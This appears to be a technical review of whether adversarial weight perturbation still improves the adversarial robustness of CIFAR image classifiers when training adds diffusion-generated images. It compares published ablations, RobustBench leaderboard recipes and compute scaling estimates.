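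The augmentation results fit the idea that weight averaging helps more when robust accuracy doesn't decline late in training. Averaging raised robust accuracy by 3.14 points with CutMix, which prevents the decline, and by 2.05 points with Cutout, which blanks out part of an image and doesn't prevent it. Without averaging, CutMix's best checkpoint was no better than that of ordinary cropping, but with averaging it was about three points better. Two regularizers can therefore reinforce each other. Extra images also prevent the decline, yet averaging gained less with them than it did on the original images, so its benefit evidently depends on more than steady accuracy late in training.

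When Rebuffi and colleagues added data, CutMix lost more of its benefit than weight averaging did. All their networks below use TRADES and weight averaging, and the attack used to test them is slightly stronger than AutoAttack alone.

| CIFAR-10 training data | Network | Without CutMix | With CutMix | CutMix gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images only | WRN-28-10 | 54.44% | 57.50% | +3.06 |
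| Original images only | WRN-70-16 | 57.17% | 60.07% | +2.90 |
| With 500,000 external images | WRN-28-10 | 63.05% | 62.06% | −0.99 |
| With 500,000 external images | WRN-70-16 | 65.88% | 66.56% | +0.68 |
| With 1 million DDPM images | WRN-28-10 | 60.73% | 60.73% | 0.00 |
| With 1 million DDPM images | WRN-70-16 | 63.58% | 64.20% | +0.62 |

On the original images, CutMix gained about three points in both the smaller and the larger network. With added data, it gained nothing or did harm in the smaller network and gained a little over half a point in the larger one. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the harm to the smaller network, a WRN-28-10, lacking the capacity to use both the altered images and the more informative external ones. The larger network's gains are modest and each comes from a single comparison, but they are nearly the same with both kinds of added data.

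CIFAR-100 doesn't follow this pattern. With a million DDPM images, CutMix raised the WRN-28-10's robust accuracy from 31.23% to 32.85%, a gain of 1.62 points, compared with 1.75 on the original images. In the WRN-70-16, adding the generated images cut the gain from 2.62 points to 1.35. Capacity can't be the whole explanation if the smaller network kept nearly all of its gain on a harder dataset. A likelier reason is that the generated images left CutMix more room to help on CIFAR-100, where they improved the smaller network by about 2.5 points, compared with 6.3 on CIFAR-10. They may have helped less because the classifier that labelled them was right only 80% of the time on CIFAR-100, compared with 96% on CIFAR-10.

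### How far the comparison carries over to AWP

If AWP behaves like these two regularizers, adding data should shrink its gain but not necessarily eliminate it, and the gain is least likely to remain for a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10. Both paired tests of AWP with RST used that network and dataset, so their near-zero gains may be weak evidence about a WRN-70-16 or about CIFAR-100.

However, the comparison is limited because AWP works differently from both CutMix and weight averaging. CutMix makes new training images, so external or generated images can replace it directly, but AWP doesn't make any images. Weight averaging doesn't change the training run, so it can't make a large training set harder to learn, as AWP does.

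CutMix and AWP also seem to have fallen short in different ways. When CutMix hurt the WRN-28-10 with external images, clean accuracy rose by 0.48 points, but the share of images lost to attack rose by 1.47. When AWP failed to help RST, both figures fell. A larger network might recover the clean accuracy and keep the extra resistance, in which case AWP would benefit from size even more than CutMix did. It might equally fit the added images so well that AWP has nothing left to improve. Testing this would require training a large network on the same added images with and without AWP, using weight averaging in both runs.

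## Tests with diffusion-generated images

The paired tests with RST used 500,000 real images, but most of the stronger recipes now use training images generated by a diffusion model. AWP has also been used with such images, but most of the published results don't show whether it helps.

In the four-run comparison, D − C is the gain from adding generated images to a network that already trains with AWP. The gain from AWP with added data is D − B, which requires a second run on the same images without AWP. These gains can differ widely. If AWP alone gives 56%, generated images alone give 62%, and both together give 62%, then D − C is six points and D − B is zero. A paper that reports only the results for AWP alone and for both together would show a six-point improvement that comes entirely from the images.

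### ADR with a million DDPM images

Wu, Wang and Chen added a million DDPM images to their CIFAR-100 training with ADR, which softens labels using an averaged copy of the network.

| Network | Clean, original images | Clean, with DDPM images | Robust, original images | Robust, with DDPM images | Change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 57.36% | 57.88% | 28.50% | 29.59% | +1.09 |
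| WRN-34-10 | 62.21% | 59.60% | 31.60% | 32.19% | +0.59 |

The runs on the original images used weight averaging, AWP and ADR together. For the runs with DDPM images, an appendix lists several changes: the SiLU activation function, a cyclical learning rate, 400 epochs instead of 200, and batches of 1,024 images instead of 128, three quarters of them generated. The smaller network was also changed to a PreAct ResNet-18. The appendix doesn't mention AWP, but it keeps all other settings from the main experiments, which include AWP with γ = 0.005. AWP was therefore probably used in every run in the table, which would make the gains of 1.09 and 0.59 points values of D − C. Wu, Wang and Chen report no run with the DDPM images but without AWP.

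These gains still bear on the overlap, because the interaction has a second form:

$$(D-B)-(C-A)=(D-C)-(B-A).$$

The gain from DDPM images without AWP, B − A, is missing here. Rebuffi and colleagues measured a gain of about 2.5 points for a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-100. Subtracting that from the 0.59 points for the WRN-34-10 gives an interaction of about −1.9. However, this figure covers ADR and AWP together, and the two networks had different baselines. Rebuffi's WRN-28-10 had a robust accuracy of about 29% before data were added, against 30.22% for the WRN-34-10 with weight averaging alone, so it had more room to improve.

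With the DDPM images, the WRN-34-10's clean accuracy also fell by 2.61 points, while the share of images lost to attack fell by 3.20 points. AWP lowered both figures for RST too. But ADR could equally be the cause here, since it lowered the same network's clean accuracy from 60.04% to 57.42% on the original images without AWP.

### Fine-tuning with S2O

Jin and colleagues used less compute to test S2O, their penalty on correlated weights, by fine-tuning WRN-28-10 networks that other groups had already trained on generated images. They fine-tuned the networks with S2O for five epochs on a million DDPM samples, at a learning rate of 0.001. The CIFAR networks came from Pang and colleagues (2022) and the Tiny ImageNet network from Wang and colleagues.

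| Dataset | Clean, before | Clean, after | Robust, before | Robust, after | Change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.61% | 88.93% | 61.0% | 61.4% | +0.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.66% | 63.77% | 31.0% | 31.2% | +0.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 65.19% | 65.28% | 31.3% | 31.6% | +0.3 |

Jin and colleagues don't mention AWP in either arm, so the table doesn't measure the gain from AWP. It also doesn't isolate the effect of S2O, because they report no network fine-tuned for the same five epochs without the penalty. A few more epochs at a low learning rate could alone produce a gain of this size.

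S2O gained 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on CIFAR-100 with a WRN-34-10 when it was active throughout training on the original images. The gains here may be smaller because the generated images had already provided most of the benefit of S2O, or because five epochs are too few for the penalty to change the weights much.

### Three of the four runs

*One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) comes closest to the full comparison on CIFAR-10. It proposes SOVR, which replaces cross-entropy only on the hardest images in each batch, using a loss that pushes the correct class's score further above the others. TSOVR combines SOVR with the TRADES penalty.

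The experiments test four losses, each on the original images alone, with AWP, and with a million DDPM images. No run combines AWP with the DDPM images. The last column below shows the robust accuracy each loss would reach with both if their gains added up in full.

| Loss | Neither | AWP | DDPM images | AWP gain | Both, if the gains added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 51.9% | 55.0% | 59.3% | +3.1 | 62.4% |
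| TRADES | 52.9% | 55.6% | 60.1% | +2.7 | 62.8% |
| SOVR | 53.1% | 56.0% | 60.9% | +2.9 | 63.8% |
| TSOVR | 53.3% | 56.4% | 60.9% | +3.1 | 64.0% |

Each measured figure is an average of three runs. The networks are WRN-34-10s when trained without added data and WRN-28-10s when trained with it. The AWP runs use the original code and the settings that Wu, Xia and Wang chose for TRADES.

Based on the table, the missing run, TRADES with both AWP and DDPM images, would reach 62.8% if the two gains added up. If they overlapped as much as the gains from AWP and the RST images did, with an interaction of about −2.6 points, it would reach 60.2%, almost the same as with the DDPM images alone. The TRADES runs with DDPM images varied by ±0.5 points, so three more runs with AWP would be enough to tell these outcomes apart, but not to detect a gain of a few tenths of a point. The 62.8% is probably too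 high as an upper estimate, because the DDPM runs used code from Rebuffi's group that includes weight averaging, and AWP seems to add less to a network that already has it.

*The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend* (2022) also keeps the generated images fixed, but varies the training method instead of AWP. Its method, UIAT, makes "inverse" adversarial examples, which are images altered to be easier to classify, and trains the network to give similar predictions on these and on the attacked images. The comparison also includes the recipe from Rebuffi's group and Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's helper-based adversarial training (HAT), which aims to lose less clean accuracy. All the networks below used a million DDPM images in training.

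| Dataset and network | Rebuffi's recipe | HAT | UIAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | 56.66% | 57.09% | 58.46% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 60.73% | 60.97% | 61.32% |
| CIFAR-100, PreAct ResNet-18 | 28.50% | 28.88% | 29.40% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 30.81% | 31.16% | 31.18% |

The training method evidently still matters with a million DDPM images. But UIAT's lead over Rebuffi's recipe shrinks from 1.80 points in the smaller network to 0.59 in the larger one on CIFAR-10, and from 0.90 to 0.37 on CIFAR-100. CutMix, by contrast, helped the larger network more. A result for AWP with generated images on a small network may therefore not hold for a large one.

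### How other regularizers fare

Without a paired test of AWP, the best available evidence is how similar techniques perform on generated images. The most striking case is *AROID* (2023), which trains a second, smaller network to choose the augmentation for each image, favouring changes that make the image more vulnerable to attack but still recognizable. On the original CIFAR-10 images, this reduced robust overfitting, shrinking the late drop in a WRN-34-10's robust accuracy from 5.6 points to 0.9. The table shows how AROID's effect on the same architecture changed with the training data.

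| Added data | Epochs | Batch size | Ordinary cropping | AROID | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 128 | 52.26% | 55.91% | +3.65 |
| 500,000 real images | 200 | 128 | 57.95% | 61.49% | +3.54 |
| 500,000 real images | 400 | 512 | 58.73% | 62.60% | +3.87 |
| 50 million generated images | 400 | 512 | 63.39% | 63.56% | +0.17 |

According to *AROID*, the gain nearly disappears because the generated images have already removed most of the robust overfitting. That fits the last row, but the gain with real images is harder to explain. AWP and CutMix lost most of their benefit in a WRN-28-10 with a similar set of 500,000 images, while AROID lost none. The baselines may explain this difference. The networks with real images used plain adversarial training and reached only 58% to 59%, whereas Rebuffi's group reached 63% with a smaller network and the same kind of data. The runs with 50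 million images follow the stronger recipe of Wang and colleagues. The table therefore does not separate the effect of more images from that of a better recipe, and either could have removed the room for improvement.

The same study tested AWP on the original images. AWP raised robust accuracy by 2.08 points with ordinary cropping (from 52.26% to 54.34%), by 1.07 points with AROID, and by only 0.36 points with AROID and weight averaging. So AWP still helped a little after augmentation had removed most of the late decline, but its benefit overlapped heavily with that of the other two techniques. If generated images have the same effect as strong augmentation, AWP may also add only a few tenths of a point when combined with generated images and weight averaging.

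Wang and colleagues tested several other regularizers on a WRN-28-10 trained with a million EDM images. Their standard recipe uses ordinary cropping and mild label smoothing, which moves a little of each label's probability from the correct class to the others. This recipe reached 63.35%.

| Change to the standard recipe | Robust accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Add Cutout | 63.30% | −0.05 |
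| Add IDBH | 63.24% | −0.11 |
| Add RandAugment | 63.12% | −0.23 |
| Add AutoAugment | 62.86% | −0.49 |
| Add CutMix | 62.81% | −0.54 |
| Remove label smoothing | 62.83% | −0.52 |

None of the five augmentations helped, not even IDBH, which Li and Spratling (2023) designed for adversarial training and which gained 3.03 points on the original images in the experiments of *AROID*. Label smoothing still added about half a point, more than chance variation between runs would usually produce. A regularizer can therefore still help after generated images have ended robust overfitting. Moving 40% of the probability instead of 10% cancelled the benefit, lowering robust accuracy to 62.87%.

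SOVR also kept its advantage over plain adversarial training, which was 1.2 points on the original images and 1.6 with a million DDPM images, although the results of plain adversarial training with DDPM images varied by ±0.9. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* explains that SOVR works mainly by reducing underfitting, which helps the network fit its training images more robustly. Generated images don't reduce underfitting and may increase it. AWP makes the training set harder to fit, so it resembles the augmentations more than it resembles SOVR, but neither comparison can replace the missing test of AWP with generated images.

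### Image quality and labels

The quality of the generated images could also change the AWP gain. Wang and colleagues varied the number of denoising steps that EDM takes and trained a WRN-28-10 on a million images from each setting. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of visual features in generated and real images and is lower when they match more closely.

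| Type of generation | Steps | FID | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional | 5 | 35.54 | 88.92% | 57.78% |
| Class-conditional | 10 | 2.48 | 90.96% | 62.81% |
| Class-conditional | 20 | 1.82 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| Class-conditional | 40 | 1.88 | 91.03% | 63.03% |
| Unconditional | 5 | 37.78 | 88.00% | 57.19% |
| Unconditional | 20 | 1.96 | 89.76% | 62.45% |

Even the worst images raised robust accuracy well above the 54.37% the group measured without generated data, but by less than half as much as the best images did. A method that compensates for too little useful data should help more when the images are poor. The tests of ADR and S2O both used DDPM images, which match real ones less closely than EDM's do. Wang and colleagues report an FID of 3.28 for DDPM on CIFAR-10 and 5.58 on CIFAR-100, against 1.82 and 2.09 for EDM. If AWP does help with DDPM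 images, especially on CIFAR-100, it may help less with a newer generator.

Labels matter separately from image realism. Class-conditional images come with labels, whereas an ordinary classifier has to label unconditional ones. The class-conditional images from ten steps had a worse FID than the unconditional ones from twenty, but gave 0.36 points more robust accuracy, probably because their labels were more reliable. Wrong labels could make AWP more or less useful, since AWP may discourage the network from memorizing them, but they also distort the direction in which AWP moves the weights.

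For larger images, adding more generated data might not remove the need for regularization. *AROID* cites work by Azizi and colleagues (2023) in which adding more than about 1.2 million synthetic ImageNet images made models worse at resolutions of 256 and 1,024 pixels but kept helping at 64. At high resolution, more generated images may therefore stop helping long before their number reaches the equivalent of 50 million for CIFAR-10.

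### From one million images to 50 million

Most of these tests used a million images, partly because DDPM sets of that size were available for download. These results may not predict AWP's effect with 50 million images, and the difference in number is only one reason.

The larger pools also contain more ambiguous images, because Wang and colleagues filtered their sets of a million CIFAR images with an ordinary classifier but kept every image in larger sets. AWP tends to make training harder, which could do more harm on these images.

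A large pool also needs a long training run to make a difference. In 400 epochs, the group's WRN-28-10 gained only 1.18 points with 50 million generated images instead of one million. It trained on only 14 million generated images, counting repeats, so most of the larger pool went unused. A comparison of AWP at 50 million images and 400 epochs would therefore use at most 14 million images, nearly all of them new to the network when it trained on them.

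The effect of training length appears in another experiment, in which the group trained a WRN-28-10 with 20 million images and batches of 2,048.

| Epochs | Robust accuracy | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 63.69% | |
| 800 | 65.66% | +1.97 |
| 1,200 | 66.31% | +0.65 |
| 1,600 | 67.14% | +0.83 |
| 2,000 | 67.22% | +0.08 |
| 2,400 | 67.31% | +0.09 |

Without generated data, doubling the run from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best robust accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%. With 20 million generated images, the network was clearly undertrained at 400 epochs, and AWP would probably have slowed training further. By 1,600 epochs, further training barely helped. AWP would then be less likely to hold back learning and could help more, since the network would also have trained on each original image hundreds of times. AWP could therefore lower robust accuracy after 400 epochs but raise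 it after 1,600 on the same images.

Choosing a checkpoint is less of a problem in these runs, because the best one came in the last 8% of training at every length and its robust accuracy was within 0.3 points of the final network's. Batch size is a bigger problem, because large image pools work best with much larger batches than most tests of AWP have used. With five million images, robust accuracy rose from 63.90% with batches of 128 to 65.50% with batches of 2,048. A γ chosen for small batches may be too small for these larger ones.

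The table can also be used to judge whether AWP is worth the extra training time. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports that AWP adds about 8% to the training time, equivalent to 32 more epochs in a 400-epoch run. At the rate of improvement between 400 and 800 epochs, those epochs would add about 0.16 points, so AWP is the better use of the time only if it adds more than that. At 1,600 epochs, the same 8% is about 128 epochs, which would add only 0.03 points, so even a very small gain from AWP would justify the extra time.

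## What the leading RobustBench entries use

Without a paired test of AWP with generated images, the training recipes of the most robust public models are indirect evidence, since they show which techniques strong groups chose. RobustBench tests all these models the same way, but each group chose its own network, images and training length, so two entries can differ in robustness for many reasons besides AWP.

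### Standings in April 2026

On 2 April 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench was a WRN-94-16 from Bartoldson and colleagues, with 73.71% robust accuracy and 300 million generated training images. *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reached 71.07% and Wang and colleagues 70.69%, each with 50 million generated images. The paper that introduced AWP had two entries, one ranked 33rd at 60.04% with 500,000 external images and one ranked 56th at 56.17% with no added data. On CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues ranked first on 3 April with 42.66%, and the AWP paper's entry ranked 30th with 28.86%.

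RobustBench ranks each network by the lowest accuracy anyone has measured for it, which can be below its AutoAttack score. MeanSparse, which modifies an already trained network, raises the leading network's AutoAttack accuracy to 75.28%. The modified network ranks second because an attack adapted to MeanSparse lowers its accuracy to 73.10%.

The leaderboard's "extra data" column counts only external images, so a network trained on 300 million generated images is listed as having no extra data. Only a note mentions the generated images. A reader who filters for entries without extra data is therefore comparing AWP's 56.17% with that network's 73.71%.

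### Which recipes include AWP

Some groups have entries both with and without added data. *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (Cui, Tian and colleagues, 2023) uses AWP for networks trained on the original images but doesn't list it in the recipe for generated images. The first table covers the six most robust CIFAR-10 networks with added data, followed by four entries that use AWP. Both tables leave out entries that modify or combine already trained networks. "Not listed" means that the paper doesn't include AWP among the training settings it describes, though the code may still use it. "Unknown" means that nothing confirms whether AWP was used.

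| Rank | CIFAR-10 entry | Network | Added images | Robust accuracy | Weight averaging | AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bartoldson and colleagues | WRN-94-16 | 300 million generated | 73.71% | Yes | Not listed |
| 3 | Bartoldson and colleagues | WRN-82-8 | 300 million generated | 71.59% | Yes | Not listed |
| 4 | Peng and colleagues | Modified WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated | 71.07% | Unknown | Not listed |
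| 5 | Wang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated | 70.69% | Yes | Not listed |
| 9 | Cui and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 20 million generated | 67.73% | Yes | Not listed |
| 10 | Wang and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 20 million generated | 67.31% | Yes | Not listed |
| 33 | Wu, Xia and Wang | WRN-28-10 | 500,000 external | 60.04% | Unknown | Yes |
| 40 | Addepalli and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | None | 57.81% | Unknown | Yes |
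| 49 | Cui and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | None | 57.09% | Unknown | Yes |
| 56 | Wu, Xia and Wang | WRN-34-10 | None | 56.17% | Unknown | Yes |

The CIFAR-100 table lists the three most robust networks with generated images and the five most robust with no added data. Two of those five use methods not mentioned so far. LAS-AT learns how to attack the images during training, and LBGAT uses an ordinary network to guide a robust one.

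| Rank | CIFAR-100 entry | Network | Added images | Robust accuracy | AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated | 42.66% | Not listed |
| 4 | Cui and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 50 million generated | 39.18% | Not listed |
| 5 | Wang and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 50 million generated | 38.77% | Not listed |
| 13 | Cui and colleagues, AutoAugment | WRN-34-10 | None | 32.52% | Yes |
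| 16 | Cui and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | None | 31.91% | Yes |
| 17 | LAS-AT | WRN-34-20 | None | 31.91% | Unknown |
| 18 | Addepalli and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | None | 31.85% | Yes |
| 19 | LBGAT | WRN-34-10 | None | 31.20% | Yes |

At least eleven entries on the two leaderboards use AWP, and all of those except the RST network of Wu, Xia and Wang were trained without added data. None of the nine entries in the tables that use generated images is listed as using AWP. The count is incomplete because the recipes of many lower entries are unconfirmed, including three of the five best CIFAR-10 networks trained on the original images alone.

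Every CIFAR-10 network known to use AWP is at least seven points below the tenth-placed entry, but at least four of the five best CIFAR-100 networks with no added data use it. Added data explain most of this contrast, so the CIFAR-10 results alone do not show that AWP is harmful.

The CIFAR-100 leaderboard also has two entries that differ almost only in their use of AWP. LBGAT with a WRN-34-10 scores 29.33% alone and 31.20% with AWP, a difference of 1.87 points. The comparison is imperfect because, according to RobustBench, the first network uses a perturbation limit of 0.031 instead of 8/255. Still, the difference is similar to the gains that controlled tests have found on the original images.

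### Cui's two recipes

Cui and colleagues come closest to showing what one group does in both settings. They proved that the KL term in TRADES has the same gradients as the sum of a weighted squared difference between class scores and a cross-entropy with soft labels. Their improved version, IKL, lets gradients flow through both predictions in the squared-difference term. It also takes that term's weights from the average prediction for the class, because the prediction for a single difficult image may be wrong.

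| Setting on CIFAR-10 | Original images | With 20 million generated images |
|---|---|---|
| AWP | Yes | Not listed |
| Network | WRN-34-10 | WRN-28-10 |
| Batch size | 128 | 2,048 |
| Epochs | 200 | 2,400 |
| Robust accuracy | 57.09% | 67.75% |

On the original images, their baseline was TRADES with AWP and an attack limit that grows during training. With generated images, they worked from the code that Wang's group had released and changed only the loss, in order to make the comparison fair. This raised robust accuracy from 67.31% to 67.75%. (The leaderboard gives 67.73%.)

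The two recipes correspond to runs C (AWP without added data) and B (added data without AWP) in the four-run comparison. Robust accuracy is 10.66 points higher in the second, but that difference combines the effects of adding images, removing AWP, and changing the network, batch size and training length. Run D, with both AWP and added data, is missing, so the published results don't show whether AWP would raise or lower the second recipe's 67.75%.

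IKL produced a smaller gain when generated images were present. On CIFAR-100, it raised robust accuracy from 30.29% to 31.91% on the original images with AWP, a gain of 1.62 points. With 50 million generated images and no AWP listed, it beat the result from Wang's group by 0.35 points. The networks differ, so the generated images may not be the only reason for the smaller gain. Still, IKL is another technique that helps clearly on the original images and only slightly at the top of the leaderboard.

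*Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, a successor paper by Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2025), also uses AWP on the original images and copies Wang's settings for generated ones. The new loss raised the CIFAR-100 result with 50 million images from 39.18% to 39.37% and left the CIFAR-10 figures unchanged. The paper is weak confirmation because it has the same lead author as the earlier one and reuses its experimental design.

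### Why a leading recipe might omit AWP

The six CIFAR-10 networks trained with generated images appear to omit AWP because they inherited a common recipe, not because each group independently decided against it. Wang and colleagues started from an implementation of the recipe by Rebuffi's group and replaced the images. Bartoldson and colleagues then kept Wang's attack, loss, label smoothing and weight averaging, and searched for better learning rates and batch sizes. Cui's group changed the loss.

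Peng and colleagues changed the architecture by adjusting the balance of depth and width, adding blocks that rescale the network's internal channels, and using smooth activation functions. They tested their design with five training methods, including TRADES and training on diffusion images, but not with AWP. Their best network scores 0.38 points higher than the one from Wang's group with the same number of generated images. If they had also added AWP, they could not have told which change produced the improvement. Changing one part of an existing method is good experimental practice, but techniques that the original method lacked tend to be left out of later work too.

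Limited compute is another reason. Wang and colleagues write that they did not have enough to measure run-to-run variation for every experiment. Training the leading network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and the hundreds of runs in the study by Bartoldson's group took more than 10²² in total. Trying four values of γ at the leading network's scale would therefore have used perhaps 40% as much compute as the whole study.

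Some of these groups may have tried AWP, found no benefit and left it out of their papers, as researchers often do with failed additions. The leaderboard would look the same if nobody had tried it, so AWP's absence is at most weak evidence that it doesn't help.

### What else the compute could buy

AWP adds about 8% to training time, so its gain has to be worth more than 8% extra compute spent in other ways. Bartoldson and colleagues provide a way to estimate this. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million weights, on between 5 and 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generator settings of different quality, and almost every image appeared only once in a run. They then fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict the loss on attacked test images. In its simplest form, the main one is

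$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{p}}+\frac{B}{D^{q}},$$

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images and the other letters are fitted constants. The second term shrinks as the network grows, and the third as the images increase. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. E and B both depend on image quality and are larger for worse images.

Training takes about 7,822 × N × D operations, where N is the network's size and D is the number of images, so with fixed compute, a larger network means fewer images. For good images, one way of fitting the scaling laws implies that the best use of ten times the compute is to make the network about 3.6 times larger and use 2.7 times as many images. For the worst images, the same method implies a network 5.4 times larger and 1.9 times as many images, because adding poor images helps less. Two other fitting methods give a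 more even split for good images.

By this standard, the WRN-70-16 from Wang's group was too large for its compute budget. It has 267 million weights and was trained on about 100 million images, counting repeats. Bartoldson's group used the same compute to train a WRN-82-8 with 79 million weights, which by the formula allows about 340 million images. Robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. A developer using the older recipe could gain 0.90 points by switching to the smaller model and more images, without extra compute. That is more than AWP added to RST in either paired test.

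Once the network and data are well matched, further gains are expensive. The formula puts the WRN-82-8 at about 2.1 × 10²⁰ operations. The leading WRN-94-16 trained on 500 million images, counting repeats, and if it has about 365 million weights, as the listed sizes of similar networks suggest, it took about 1.4 × 10²¹. Nearly seven times the compute therefore bought 2.12 points. If accuracy rises evenly with the logarithm of compute between these two networks, the following amounts of extra compute would buy:

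| Extra compute | Estimated gain in robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8%, the cost of AWP | 0.08 points |
| 57% | 0.5 points |
| 100%, the cost of one more full run | 0.8 points |

These are rough estimates from two networks, but they suggest that AWP is worth the extra compute if it adds even a tenth of a point. Testing whether it does requires a second full-size run. Putting that compute into the first run instead would double its training budget, which should reliably add about 0.8 points. A group trying to set a record with one large run therefore has good reason to skip the test, even if AWP would probably help a little. Smaller pilot runs take less compute, but the best γ may change with the network and the number of images.

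A developer might prefer to spend the compute AWP adds on training a smaller network that takes less compute to run. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, halving the network from its best size takes only about 10% more training compute for the same predicted loss. By the formula, the smaller network would need about 2.2 times as many images. With roughly the extra compute AWP needs, which doesn't change the network's size, a developer could therefore halve the network and expect the same robustness.

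The leading runs also have less need for AWP in one respect, because they repeat generated images very little. They do repeat the original images, using one for every seven generated ones. If the 500 million images include both kinds, the leading network trained on each original image about 1,250 times, so it could have memorized them. But Bartoldson's group also trained a network on generated images alone, and it reached 71.7%, about the same as the 71.59% of the WRN-82-8, whose training included originals. The two networks may differ in size, but the result suggests that memorizing the original images is not what limits robustness at this scale.

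More scaling will not remove all the errors either. The scaling laws predict a ceiling of about 90% robust accuracy, and reaching it would take around 10³⁰ operations. Part of the reason for the ceiling is that some attacked images no longer match their labels, so no training method, including AWP, should be expected to classify them as labelled. Three members of Bartoldson's group and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 test images on which the leading network failed under attack, and the group used their answers to judge 727 of the images invalid. Without those 727, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49%.

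### Similarity between generated and test images

*Rethinking RobustBench* argues that the leaderboard overstates how well networks trained on generated images handle new pictures. A generator that produces millions of images will, by chance, produce some that closely resemble particular test images, so a network can train on near-copies of its test images. The paper calls this an "implicit information advantage".

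The evidence is that, in a space of visual features, the generated sets are much more similar to the test images than the original training set is. The test images that benefit most from generated data also have the highest similarity. As mentioned earlier, the most similar 1% of the images can also match the full set. There seems to be no published reply.

Generated images that resemble test images may help because they are realistic, in which case they should help with new photographs too. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) supports this explanation. It ranked six million DDPM images by how easily a second network could tell them from real ones, then split them into ten equal groups. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 plus the most realistic group was up to four points more robust than one trained with the least realistic group instead. The ranking measured closeness to real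 images in general, not to particular test images.

Any large sample of the right kind of image would probably resemble the test set too. Fifty million new photographs of the same ten classes would include close matches to many test images, and few people would call the resulting robustness inflated. The concern is more serious if the generator reproduces near-copies of test images that were in its training set. A freshly collected test set would help show whether the current scores are inflated. If they are, generated data would give a much smaller advantage on the new images.

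Near-copies of test images among the generated images would inflate the robust accuracy of both runs with added data (B and D), so a direct comparison between AWP and generated images (C against B) would unfairly favour the images. The AWP gain with added data (D − B) is more reliable because both networks train on the same images, but it could still be too small. If near-copies help the network classify many test images correctly, AWP has fewer errors left to fix on the benchmark than it would have on new images. Researchers could easily check this by measuring the AWP gain separately on the test images that least resemble the generated ones.
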